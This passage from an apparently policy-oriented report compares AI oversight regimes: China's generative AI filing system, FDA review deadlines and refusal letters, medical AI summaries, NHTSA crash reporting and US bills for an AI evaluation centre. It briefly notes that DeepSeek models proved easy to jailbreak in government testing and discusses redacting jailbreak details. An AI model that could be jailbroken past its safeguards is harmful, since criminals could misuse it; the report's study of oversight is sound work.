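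Clearance is also weak evidence that a model resists attack. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's service was on the cleared list by March 2025. Six months later, CAISI found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak. The two results are compatible because CAISI tested the models without the Chinese service's filters, and the newer Chinese standard does not specifically require the question bank to include jailbreaks.

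### Who runs the tests?

The provider does much of the testing. Under the standard, it builds the question banks and keeps records. The standard's methods are also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluation institutions. An outside inspector could use several of them, including reading the provider's logs, interviewing staff and entering questions into the live service. But the standard does not specify who runs the tests that decide an application, or whether officials use their own questions.

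A company that writes its own questions can choose easy ones and still meet the minimum numbers, which only ensure that it covers every risk. Officials could correct for this by testing the model themselves, but without published results, outsiders can't see how often a company's score differs from an official one.

### Political control and safety share one score

The "core values" group includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the "national image" and threats to national unity. It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many other countries restrict. In a note on an earlier version of the requirements, CSET distinguished internationally recognised risks, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, from rules on discussing Chinese politics and history that are specific to China's censored internet.

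A company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The set of questions the model should answer must cover the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and its answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a filtering list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) says that political requirements are increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and run.

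Companies already have the scores from the safety part of the test, so publishing them would take little time. Scores for privacy, discrimination or medical accuracy would help customers compare services without revealing the test questions.

Political censorship gives the CAC a reason for secrecy that British and American evaluators don't have. Publishing the questions and keywords would show where the limits on speech are, and publishing the failed answers would spread the banned material. A single overall score would reveal neither, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a service scored 97% because it protects privacy well or because it never criticises the government. Nor could they tell whether a rejected service was dangerous or politically unwelcome.

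### What becomes public

The CAC publishes a list of newly cleared models about every two months. The list gives each model's name, filing company, location and filing number, according to DataGuidance's *CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services*. Launched services should also display the name and filing number of the model they use, so customers can check it against the list.

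These lists show which companies are active in the market and where. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* recommends China's registration data to foreign investors and policymakers who want to know what Chinese companies are building. Under the standard, companies should also tell users what a service is suitable for, what its limitations are and what personal information it collects.

The latest notice, Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals for successful filings and registrations. It does not give:

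- test scores, or the questions behind them
- the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals
- the reasons for any refusal
- any conditions that a company had to accept
- the date on which each company applied.

The national notice came out on 20 November and covered services cleared in September and October, 20 to 80 days earlier. Local regulators can be quicker. Shanghai issued at least five announcements between mid-July and early September.

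The next table combines the CAC's latest totals with earlier ones from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The monthly figures are averages since the previous row, except in the first row, where they are averages for 2024.

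| Date | Services filed | New filings a month | Services registered | New registrations a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 | – |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 37 | 435 | 28 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 40 | 598 | 27 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 | 955 | 89 |

These figures count registered services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. One company can file several services, and many services can use the same model.

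### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Several new rules apply after a service has launched. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Incident reports go to officials rather than the public. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* also describes new rules that give most network operators four hours to report larger security incidents to the provincial regulator. A separate guide for generative AI calls for an immediate report if, for example, a serious failure affects more than 10,000 users. The guide covers both mass data leaks and serious violations of socialist core values, so political and safety incidents go through the same channel.

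Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC counted its first filing of this type in September or October. Readers cannot tell from the total whether other companies had applied, were still waiting or had withdrawn their products.

The CAC has also begun to count services that run directly on phones. It cleared seven in July and three more in September and October.

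Enforcement has grown too. A 2025 campaign targeted models that companies had not filed, among other abuses. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than six times the number of services then filed or registered, though it probably includes many small apps and chatbots, and breaches unrelated to filing.

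### How long does clearance take?

Under the 2023 rules, the review has no deadline, unlike American drug approval, which has time goals. The CAC's notices don't include how long companies waited. The best-documented case is Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones.

Sostav reports that Apple began submitting parts of the system in early 2025 and that China paused the review that June. The CAC cleared it on 8 July 2026, about a year and a half after the first submissions. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) gives the full filing number, which includes the digits 20250616. If those digits are the date of the formal application, 16 June 2025, approval took 387 days from that date.

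Apple is a poor guide to the usual wait for approval. It is a foreign company, and most foreign models, including those of OpenAI and Google, are not officially available in China. Apple also had to build in technology from Alibaba and Baidu, so engineering may account for some of the time. The launch did not immediately follow clearance. Reuters' *Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China* (2026) noted that the regulator gave no release date, and in mid-October ITHome still described the launch as upcoming.

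### Has prior approval slowed Chinese releases?

Prior approval has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing AI services quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and others kept releasing new models through 2025, and by June 2026 more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI. The CAC cleared more than three times as many services a month in late 2026 as in 2024.

That growth doesn't show that reviews became faster. The 133 filings completed in September and October could have come from 140 applications that each took two weeks, or from 500 applications with most still waiting. Without the number of applications and the dates, readers can't tell these cases apart. The totals also leave out any company that gave up, or never applied because it expected a refusal.

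Most model updates probably don't need a new filing. In September and October, only one service changed its filing details, although the CAC had more than 1,100 on its list and Chinese developers update their models often. A company may therefore wait for approval once, then improve the model under its own checks. That would be faster than reviewing every new model, but the version people use could differ greatly from the one officials cleared.

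Companies can also offer a model abroad or to businesses before they open a service to the Chinese public, so the date a Chinese model first appears abroad is a poor guide to how long its domestic clearance took. CSET's translators doubt that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration".

Even with good data on waiting times, comparing China with the United States would be difficult because American restrictions also limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. A better test would compare Chinese services that needed a full filing with similar ones that needed only registration. Registrations have recently grown much faster, from 68 in May and June to 224 in September and October. Companies may be choosing registration to save time, or because it is cheaper to build on someone else's model.

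None of this shows that withholding the results makes clearance faster, since the CAC could publish scores after a service launches.

Releasing a model abroad may soon involve more official checks. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models. It said most AI technology could still be exported and that it would simplify the process for open-source releases. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed registrations for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax said its registration with the Ministry of Commerce covered some models it had not yet released.

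## What do drugs, medical AI and driverless cars show about deadlines and disclosure?

China's internet regulator has no review deadline and publishes no waiting times, so its record can't show how a deadline affects a review. The FDA's record is much more useful because Congress gave the agency deadlines for new drugs in 1992, and researchers have since tracked what happened to hundreds of the drugs it approved. The records on medical devices and driverless cars contain less about deadlines but a good deal about what companies disclose when the rules give them discretion.

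### Fees in return for deadlines

By the early 1990s, critics had complained for two decades that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between Congress, the FDA, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees, the FDA would use the money to hire more reviewers, and patients would get new drugs sooner.

The FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug is counted from the day the company submits its application. At first the agency had 6 months for a priority drug, one that improves substantially on existing treatments, and 12 months for any other. After 1997, the 12-month limit fell to 10 months. The agency had to meet the deadline for 90% of applications and could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it fell short.

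The deadline is for a decision, not an approval, so the FDA can meet it by refusing a drug. Once the deadline has passed, the application can no longer count towards the FDA's target for on-time decisions, so reviewers have less reason to hurry.

Review deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. Before the 1992 law that introduced the deadlines, the rate had been lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. Approvals of standard drugs clustered in the twelfth month until 1997 and in the tenth month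 after that.

### Were drugs approved just before a deadline less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, who built the model of a reputation-minded regulator, published the first evidence on this with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Their 2008 paper, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times.

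The FDA disputed the result. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse one, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them, but Carpenter later admitted to mistakes in the data and published corrected figures. These showed that 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*.

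Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The FDA was right to care about small errors in the data, because moving just four or five drugs from one group to the other would remove much of the difference.

In a 2011 paper, Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006 and allowed for differences between diseases, companies and types of review. The table gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between near-deadline drugs and the rest.

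| Later event | Odds ratio for near-deadline drugs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 3.27 | Yes |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | Yes |
| Company stops selling one form of the drug, such as a particular tablet | 1.54 | No |

If 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, for example, 6.92 would imply a withdrawal rate of about 12% for near-deadline drugs. Near-deadline drugs also attracted more safety alerts.

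The difficulty of some drugs may partly explain this pattern. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely to be still under review when the deadline approaches, and they might have caused problems whenever the FDA approved them. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer. Carpenter and colleagues also found much the same pattern when they matched near-deadline drugs with similar ones. They accept that a study of past decisions can't rule out hidden differences between the drugs.

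The study also left out every drug that the FDA refused. If reviewers in a hurry turned down good drugs that they would have approved with a few more weeks, these figures would not include the harm to patients.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when reviewers consult outside experts and settle the wording of the label. In a 2003 inspector general's survey, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications, and inspectors found that the deadlines encouraged a rush to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that usually meets in public. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline seemed less likely to get a committee review too, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

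Consulting the public panel doesn't always slow approval. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review, describes a study in which the FDA approved drugs sooner when a larger share of the panel had voted for them. If that relationship is causal, skipping the panel to save time could sometimes delay approval.

Abolishing formal deadlines would probably not end the rush. Cohen, Gurun and Li's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, even where no quota or reporting rule explains it. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including deaths. *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that about 20% of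 approvals come in the December surges. An even spread would put about 8% in the whole month. According to the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest spreading approvals out or giving some of the rushed ones a second look.

### Did patients gain from faster reviews?

Even if drugs approved near the deadline were riskier than others, the 1992 law could still have done more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the law and put a value on the extra months for patients and for the companies selling the drugs. They compared that value with the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the law and that later left the market for safety reasons.

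Philipson and Sun summarise the gain as $18–31 billion and the safety cost as at most $5.6–16.6 billion. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a 2005 working paper, estimates that faster access saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the drugs later withdrawn led to the loss of at most about 56,000. That upper limit is meant to favour the law's critics, since it includes harm from drugs that the FDA might have approved anyway.

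But the estimate of harm relies on reports that doctors, patients and companies chose to send to the FDA. The agency warns against using these reports to calculate how common a side effect is, because so many cases go unreported. By these reports, Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004, caused 1,349 deaths. In 2005, David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues compared Californian patients who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers, and estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart problems in the US. If 44% of those were fatal, as they assumed, Vioxx killed between about 39,000 and 62,000 people.

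The difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The economists assumed that each death took away 16.2 years of life. At that rate, Graham's lower estimate of deaths means that Vioxx alone led to about 627,000 lost years, twice the highest estimate of the years the law saved.

This doesn't prove that the deadlines did net harm. Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions, and the FDA might well have approved Vioxx without a deadline. The law also paid for more reviewers, so some of the gain in speed came from extra funding rather than time pressure. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines may have had a positive net effect. But the Vioxx figures do show that one rare mistake with a widely used product can outweigh years of gains from speed, so any estimate of the best review window is only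 as reliable as its assumptions about the worst case.

### What refusal letters reveal

When the FDA refuses a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the problems and often explains how the company could win approval. For decades the agency kept these letters secret, so investors, doctors and patients in the United States usually had only the company's account of the refusal. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug, as Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) notes.

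In 2015, Peter Lurie and other FDA officials checked companies' public accounts of the agency's refusal letters against the letters themselves. They took all 61 applications that first received a refusal letter from the agency's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013, broke the letters into 687 separate statements, and looked for each statement in the company's press releases.

- The press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. They matched 16% of statements on whether the drug worked and 15% of those on safety, according to RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*.
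- Companies issued no press release at all for 18% of the letters, and 21% of the releases matched nothing in the letter, BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reported.
- When the FDA asked for a new clinical trial, companies left this out about 40% of the time, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters* (2025).

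The 14% figure may make companies look worse than they were. The average letter contained about 11 statements, many of them technical, and nobody expects a press release to repeat them all. Failing to mention a new trial is more serious, because a trial can take years and cost a small company most of its money, and an investor would want to know that.

Lurie argued for publishing the letters but thought this would probably require the FDA to change its regulations, according to The Rheumatologist. Ten years later, the agency published the letters without changing its regulations.

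In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters and called this "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that the letters were about drugs the FDA had since approved, and that most were already in its public approval files. The FDA took the more important step that September, when it released 89 letters about drugs it had not approved and promised to publish future letters promptly.

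In April 2026, a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, which called the agency's publication of rejection letters unlawful. The company wanted the FDA to warn drugmakers before publishing their letters and give them 10 days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. Some of the letters had revealed applications that the drugmakers had never announced. The company also claimed that one letter gave competitors "a roadmap" to approval.

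The FDA stopped publishing new letters that month while it considered the petition (Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*). It released 14 more on 10 July, including one that was 78 days old and one for a rejection the company had announced that day (Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026)). By November it appeared to have stopped again (Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026)). The agency had also quietly shelved a scheme for very fast reviews. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who championed both policies, had left in May.

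The policy was vulnerable because it had no clear legal basis, and a publication policy that depends on one official's enthusiasm can end when that official leaves. FDA rules treat even the existence of an application as confidential, and a former chief of staff at the agency said that publishing some of the letters was "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026). The FDA has proposed a rule to fix this and asked Congress for explicit authority.

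### Did publishing the letters change anything?

Financial analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* say companies now give more detail about refusals, because the FDA's letter would quickly contradict a misleading account. Disc Medicine published its letter alongside its own announcement. But Ritu Baral, the analyst who made the case most strongly, said she had not seen a formal measurement of the effect. Such a study would be fairly simple, because somebody could repeat Lurie's comparison on the new letters, and this time outsiders could check the results.

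The letters may also help companies prepare better applications. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found that more than half of the published refusals involved manufacturing problems, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*. A company that reads the letters and fixes similar problems before applying could avoid a second review. Nobody has yet shown that this happens often enough to shorten the average wait.

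Publishing a letter doesn't lengthen the review, because the FDA has already made its decision and written the letter, but lawyers must then remove trade secrets. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the president of 1Day Sooner, a group that advocates for volunteers in clinical trials, raises the possibility of using AI for these redactions. The 10 days' notice that the petition asked for would delay a letter's publication but not a drug's approval, so it looks like a small concession.

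Publication can also expose the regulator to criticism. Capricor Therapeutics complained that the FDA had published its letter without warning and accused the agency of misinterpreting its data. Readers could then compare the FDA's account with the company's, which had previously been the only one public.

### Medical AI and the public summary

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, such as software that flags a possible stroke on a brain scan. For most of them, the company showed that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. This process is very different from a drug review. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the device is at least as safe and effective. The FDA aims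 to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company.

This route is quick because reviewers can concentrate on the differences, but small losses can accumulate. If each of five successive stroke detectors caught 1 percentage point fewer strokes than its predicate, the fifth would catch 5 points fewer than the original, even though each had performed almost as well as the one before it.

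A company that uses this route normally writes a summary, which the FDA must publish within 30 days of clearing the device. The summary has to identify the predicate, describe the new device and its intended use, and compare the two devices' technology. If the company relied on performance tests, the summary must also briefly discuss the tests and the company's conclusions. Instead of writing a summary, a company can promise to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks.

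The rules for these summaries do not specifically require the facts a hospital would need to judge an AI product, such as whose scans the developer used to train it. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 points, such as the training data, the patients in the tests and the device's accuracy. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for medical machine learning in 2021.

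FDA reviewers see the full application, so a low score doesn't mean that the agency cleared a device without evidence. But a hospital choosing between two stroke detectors has to rely on the companies' marketing or run its own tests. The FDA met its duty to publish a document about each device, but most of the documents were of little use for comparing devices. A requirement to publish summaries for frontier models could easily fail in the same way, and the EU's Code has a similar weakness.

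### Updating a device without a new review

AI software improves through retraining, but if every significant update needed a new clearance, companies would often leave outdated versions in use. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong.

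Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumours on scans of adults. Its plan allows retraining on images from new brands of scanner if the retrained software finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If it finds 94%, the company can release it immediately and keep a record for inspectors, but if it finds 91%, the company can't release it under the plan. The company would need a new application to extend the product to children, because the plan doesn't mention them.

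Under an American change plan, the FDA agrees to the test and the pass mark once, at the start, and later updates involve no wait. China has a looser version, in which providers reassess updated models in-house using test questions they write themselves. The American plan works because finding tumours is one narrow task with a correct answer for each scan. A developer that retrains a frontier model, however, can't list in advance everything the new version might be able to do.

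### Crash reports for automated driving

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, learns about most problems after the cars are on the road. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human watches the road, or an automated driving system, which does all the driving in at least some places and conditions, as in a driverless taxi. The order applied if the technology had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

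Reporting duties only help if companies report honestly. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. The incomplete disclosure delayed the company far more than a full report would have.

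NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025 as part of a new framework for automated vehicles, which the Transportation Department announced that April. One of the framework's stated principles was to enable commercial deployment of these vehicles, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the country was in a race with China. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let manufacturers develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process. The amended order took effect in June.

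In an invented example, a car with driver assistance switched on drifts off the motorway and hits a barrier. Nobody is hurt and the airbags don't inflate, but the car is so damaged that it has to be towed away. The table shows what the manufacturer had to do before and after the amendment, and how its duties would change if the facts were different.

| Version of the crash | Before June 2025 | After June 2025 |
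|---|---|---|
| As described: driver assistance, car towed, no injury or airbags | Report within 1 day of learning of it | No report |
| The same, but an airbag inflates | Report within 1 day | Report within 5 days |
| The same as the original, but the car is a driverless taxi | Report within 1 day | Report still due, with more time to file |
| A driverless taxi scrapes the barrier, causing $600 of damage, and drives on | Monthly report | No report, because the damage is below $1,000 |

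The longer deadlines are easy to defend, since a report written after five days is likely to contain more facts than one written overnight. The lost reports matter more, because a driver-assistance system that repeatedly steers cars into barriers would be worth investigating even if the first few drivers were unhurt.

The amendment probably didn't speed up deployment much. Companies file these reports after a crash, and filing one doesn't keep other cars off the road. The change saved staff time and probably reduced bad publicity. If publicity makes cities or customers hesitate, fewer reports could help a company expand, but only by withholding information they would have used.

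Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla routinely claimed confidentiality for its written accounts through 2025, while Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, generally left them public. Readers could count Tesla's reported crashes but often could not tell whether the car had caused a crash or had been hit while stopped at a red light.

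The crash counts are also hard to compare between companies. The order doesn't make companies report how many miles their vehicles drive, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars. A manufacturer whose cars send crash data back automatically will also learn of and report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.

### Which lessons apply to frontier models?

The drug studies depend on conditions that frontier models lack. Before a drug trial begins, the company and the FDA agree on an endpoint, such as survival after two years, and the trial usually has a comparison group. If the drug later proves harmful, the FDA can add a warning or the company can withdraw it, and researchers can count these warnings and withdrawals. Evaluations of frontier models have no agreed endpoint or pass mark.

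There are also too few models to calculate whether hurried evaluations miss more problems, and there will be for some years. Carpenter and colleagues needed 337 drugs for their study. If 5% of CAISI's first 40 evaluations covered a model that later caused a severe problem, there would be only two cases to study.

The finding about the end of a review probably applies to AI evaluators too. Evaluators working towards a launch date have the same reason as FDA staff to leave consultation and the wording of warnings until last, and they will cut those tasks if testing overruns. AISI and CAISI are in some ways worse placed than the FDA, because an FDA reviewer who runs out of time can refuse the drug and still meet the deadline, while an evaluator with no veto can only stop testing.

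The refusal letters are the closest parallel, because a frontier developer, like a drug company, describes its own product to the public, while the government often has an independent assessment that outsiders can't see. Lurie's study gives reason to expect the two accounts to differ, as OpenAI's and AISI's did for GPT-6 Astra. But an AI evaluator that published its assessments would have to redact more than trade secrets, because a detailed account of a jailbreak is more likely to help a criminal than a letter about a faulty factory is.

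Comparing a new product with a predicate, an earlier product already on the market, works poorly for frontier models. Two stroke detectors do the same job, but a new frontier model may do something no earlier model could, and developers often build new models for this reason. The EU Code relies on such a comparison when it exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from public summaries. This could let safety decline gradually from one model to the next, as it can when each medical device is compared with the one before it.

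Crash reporting works because a crash happens at a known time and place, leaves visible damage, and usually involves a company that can identify the car. Little of this is true of a cyberattack that used an AI model. Incidents inside a developer's own tests, such as the Hugging Face attack, are easier to count, so a reporting duty should start with these and set a low threshold. In the United States, even after the 2025 amendment, a driverless-taxi company must report a crash that causes more than $1,000 of damage, while California's SB 53 treats property damage from a frontier model as catastrophic only when it exceeds $1 billion.

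## Which institutional designs change the balance?

Seven design choices largely determine how long an oversight body can examine a model and how much it publishes. Lawmakers choose whether developers must give access, what happens when a deadline passes, and whether the body must publish by a fixed date. They also choose who receives which details, whether the evaluator is separate from bodies that promote the industry or set the standard, who pays, and whether independent auditors do part of the work. As of early December 2026, rival proposals in the US Congress differed on most of these choices, and none had become law.

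### Bills to give the US centre a basis in law

The executive branch created CAISI, now CAISSI, and can redirect or close it without asking Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called it "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

Two bills would write the centre into law. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties reintroduced in February, would have the centre promote voluntary standards. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* notes that an earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act but put off funding decisions, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced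 by House Science* (2026). Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish, but a developer could still refuse to hand over a model unless the law also required access.

Funding may matter more than legal status. A House draft from June would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Associated Press puts the centre's current funding at $10 million, while *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way, puts it at $15 million. Authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, so the centre would still have to secure it in each year's budget.

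Three stronger bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, although most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, the National AI Charter Act, borrows from the licensing of national banks (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026).

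| Proposal | Who would evaluate models or developers? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The new regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verification organisations, and auditors | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge |
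| National AI Charter Act | Isolated government testing facilities | Federal authorities, by refusing approval of a high-risk system |

It would be hard to find enough votes in Congress for any of these. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need 4 Republican senators to pass, or 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto by President Trump.

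### Must developers give access?

Under a voluntary system, the developer decides whether and when testers get a model. A compulsory system sets a minimum level of access that every developer must give, including one that expects bad results. The best evidence for compulsion is that AISI's published tests of unreleased models cover only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The main objection to compulsion is that it could make developers less helpful. A company that has to comply may leave the matter to its lawyers and hand over only what the law requires. AISI got to read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning, with the cyber filters off, under a voluntary agreement. But a law can set a minimum and leave developers free to offer more. The SAFE AI Act would also put evaluators inside companies, where they could see more than a finished model.

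Voluntary systems can also delay releases. OpenAI planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 in June 2026 but began with a limited preview at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes OpenAI's statement and an Axios report of 8 July that officials had given "the green light" for a broad launch. The think tank considers this effectively a form of licensing. No law required OpenAI to wait, and no published rule limited the delay. A compulsory review with a written time limit might have been quicker.

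Under Anthropic's draft, according to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to go to court and foresee a catastrophe in the near future. The thresholds for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, match those in California's SB 53. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, since the government suspended two of its models in June. But Anthropic received the government's evidence only verbally, and a court hearing would have made officials present it to someone outside the executive branch. The drawback is that officials might be unable to prove a threat this large before any harm had happened.

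### What happens when a deadline passes?

A deadline for an evaluator needs a default that determines whether the developer may release the model or must keep waiting if the evaluator is late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, reviewed a framework with compulsory testing by CAISI that lets developers release a model if CAISI runs out of time. The strength of the testing requirement would then depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time.

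Suppose developers finish six models every quarter and the centre can review four. If developers may release on time regardless, two models a quarter go on sale without a finished review. If they must wait, the queue grows by two a quarter, and after a year eight models are waiting, which is six months of work for the centre. More staff would reduce both the loss of safety under the first default and the loss of speed under the second.

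FDA drug reviews show that deadlines change behaviour. Approvals bunched just before the deadline, and the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. For AI, allowing release by default when the deadline passes could make this worse, because a developer could answer questions slowly until time ran out. If release were barred instead, the evaluator would lose a reason to hurry.

A law could reduce both problems by starting the review period only when the testers have working access and all the documents. It could also allow one extension of fixed length and require officials to publish the reasons for it. Developers would object that officials might call a submission incomplete to gain time. A published checklist would make that harder.

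A waiting period could also apply to a company's own use of a model before it goes on sale. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop more advanced successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Customers might not have to wait, because such a rule restricts internal use. Evaluators could use those weeks for testing.

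### Separating the evaluator from promoters and standard-setters

An evaluator that answers to officials who promote the industry may face pressure to find fewer problems or publish less. In June 2026, White House officials could stop CAISI's reports with an instruction because no law protected its right to publish. Congress separated similar roles in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new agency.

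Putting the centre into law would not necessarily make it independent. Under the text that the House Science Committee (2026) considered, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director through an under secretary. Giving the director a fixed term and an explicit right to publish would protect the centre more than renaming it.

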